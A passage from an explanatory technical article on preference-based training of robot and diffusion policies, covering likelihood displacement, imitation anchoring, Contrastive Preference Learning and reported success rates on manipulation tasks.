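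The failure resembles likelihood displacement in language models. To train a diffusion policy, researchers add noise to a recorded action and have the network predict that noise. The squared prediction error stands in for the negative log-likelihood, so a larger error means the policy is less likely to produce the action. The preference loss depends on the gap between the error for the chosen segment, $e_w$, and the error for the rejected one, $e_l$. If $e_w$ rises from 1 to 5 and $e_l$ from 1 to 10, the loss falls even though the policy has become worse at producing both segments. When Shan and colleagues trained a policy without an anchor, it favoured the chosen segment more often, but its errors on both segments rose sharply. A fixed reference policy reduced the rise but did not prevent it, because it adds only a constant offset for each pair.

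Their imitation term penalises the average error over the whole dataset, including the rejected segments. It derives from a forward KL penalty towards the policy that produced the data. If the dataset consists of the preference pairs themselves, an imitation weight of $\mu$ changes the quantity that training lowers from $e_w - e_l$ to, on average,

$$e_w - e_l + \mu\,\frac{e_w+e_l}{2} = \left(1+\frac{\mu}{2}\right)e_w - \left(1-\frac{\mu}{2}\right)e_l$$

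At $\mu = 0.5$, the coefficients are 1.25 for the chosen segment and 0.75 for the rejected one, so the loss pushes against the rejected segment 0.6 times as strongly as it pushes towards the chosen one. Imitating everything in the dataset therefore still favours the better behaviour, as long as $\mu$ is not too large.

Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023) had already reduced the penalty on rejected behaviour directly in *Contrastive Preference Learning*. Their loss compares the total log-probability of the actions in two segments and uses no reference policy. They show that many policies can minimise this loss, including some that favour actions absent from the data. To break the tie, they multiply the rejected segment's total by a factor $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, much as DPO-Shift later did for language models. If both totals fall by 10, the difference between them does not change, but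 at $\lambda = 0.5$ the weighted difference falls by 5 and the loss rises.

Training with preferences clearly worked better than imitation alone in these robot-arm tasks. Hejna and colleagues collected their data from policies that succeeded about half the time, and Shan and colleagues used the same data. With the 20,000-segment version of the data, imitating all the behaviour and then only the preferred segments succeeded 51% of the time on average across six tasks. Contrastive preference learning reached 68%, and diffusion policies trained with preferences and continued imitation reached 71%. These two methods use different kinds of policy, so the three-point difference does not show which loss is better.

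Preferences may have helped more here than in Kashiwa because of the quality of the data. The driving planner already performed well on the comfort and hard-safety checks, and its chosen paths came from competent humans. The robot policies had mediocre examples to imitate, and even the preferred segment of a pair could be poor. The comparisons indicated which parts of that behaviour to favour. However, the comparison labels were unusually reliable because Hejna and colleagues generated them with a policy trained to succeed every time. A separate test used 100 or 500 human judgements per task. On three simulated walking and hopping tasks, contrastive preference learning beat a method that first learns a reward, but on a fourth it scored 48 to that method's 72.

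In Hejna and colleagues' experiments, training the policy by imitation first improved contrastive preference learning in some cases and made it worse in others. They suggest that it helps when actions outside the data are harmful, because it starts the policy closer to the recorded behaviour. More comparisons per segment helped in five of the six tasks, as one would expect if each comparison leaves the policy less freedom to drift.

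Preference pairs are harder to collect from physical robots. *Human-assisted Robotic Policy Refinement via Action Preference Optimization* (2025) argues that recording two attempts under identical conditions is infeasible outside the laboratory, so its method learns from human interventions instead. *Preference Aligned Visuomotor Diffusion Policies for Deformable Object Manipulation* (2026) describes KTO, an alternative that needs only a good or bad label for each attempt, but notes that preference training of diffusion models still has a limited role in robot manipulation. An adapter trained with DPO on human-labelled pairs passed validation on the Kashiwa vehicle in April 2026. The adapter trained with DPO, imitation and SAM has run only in simulation.
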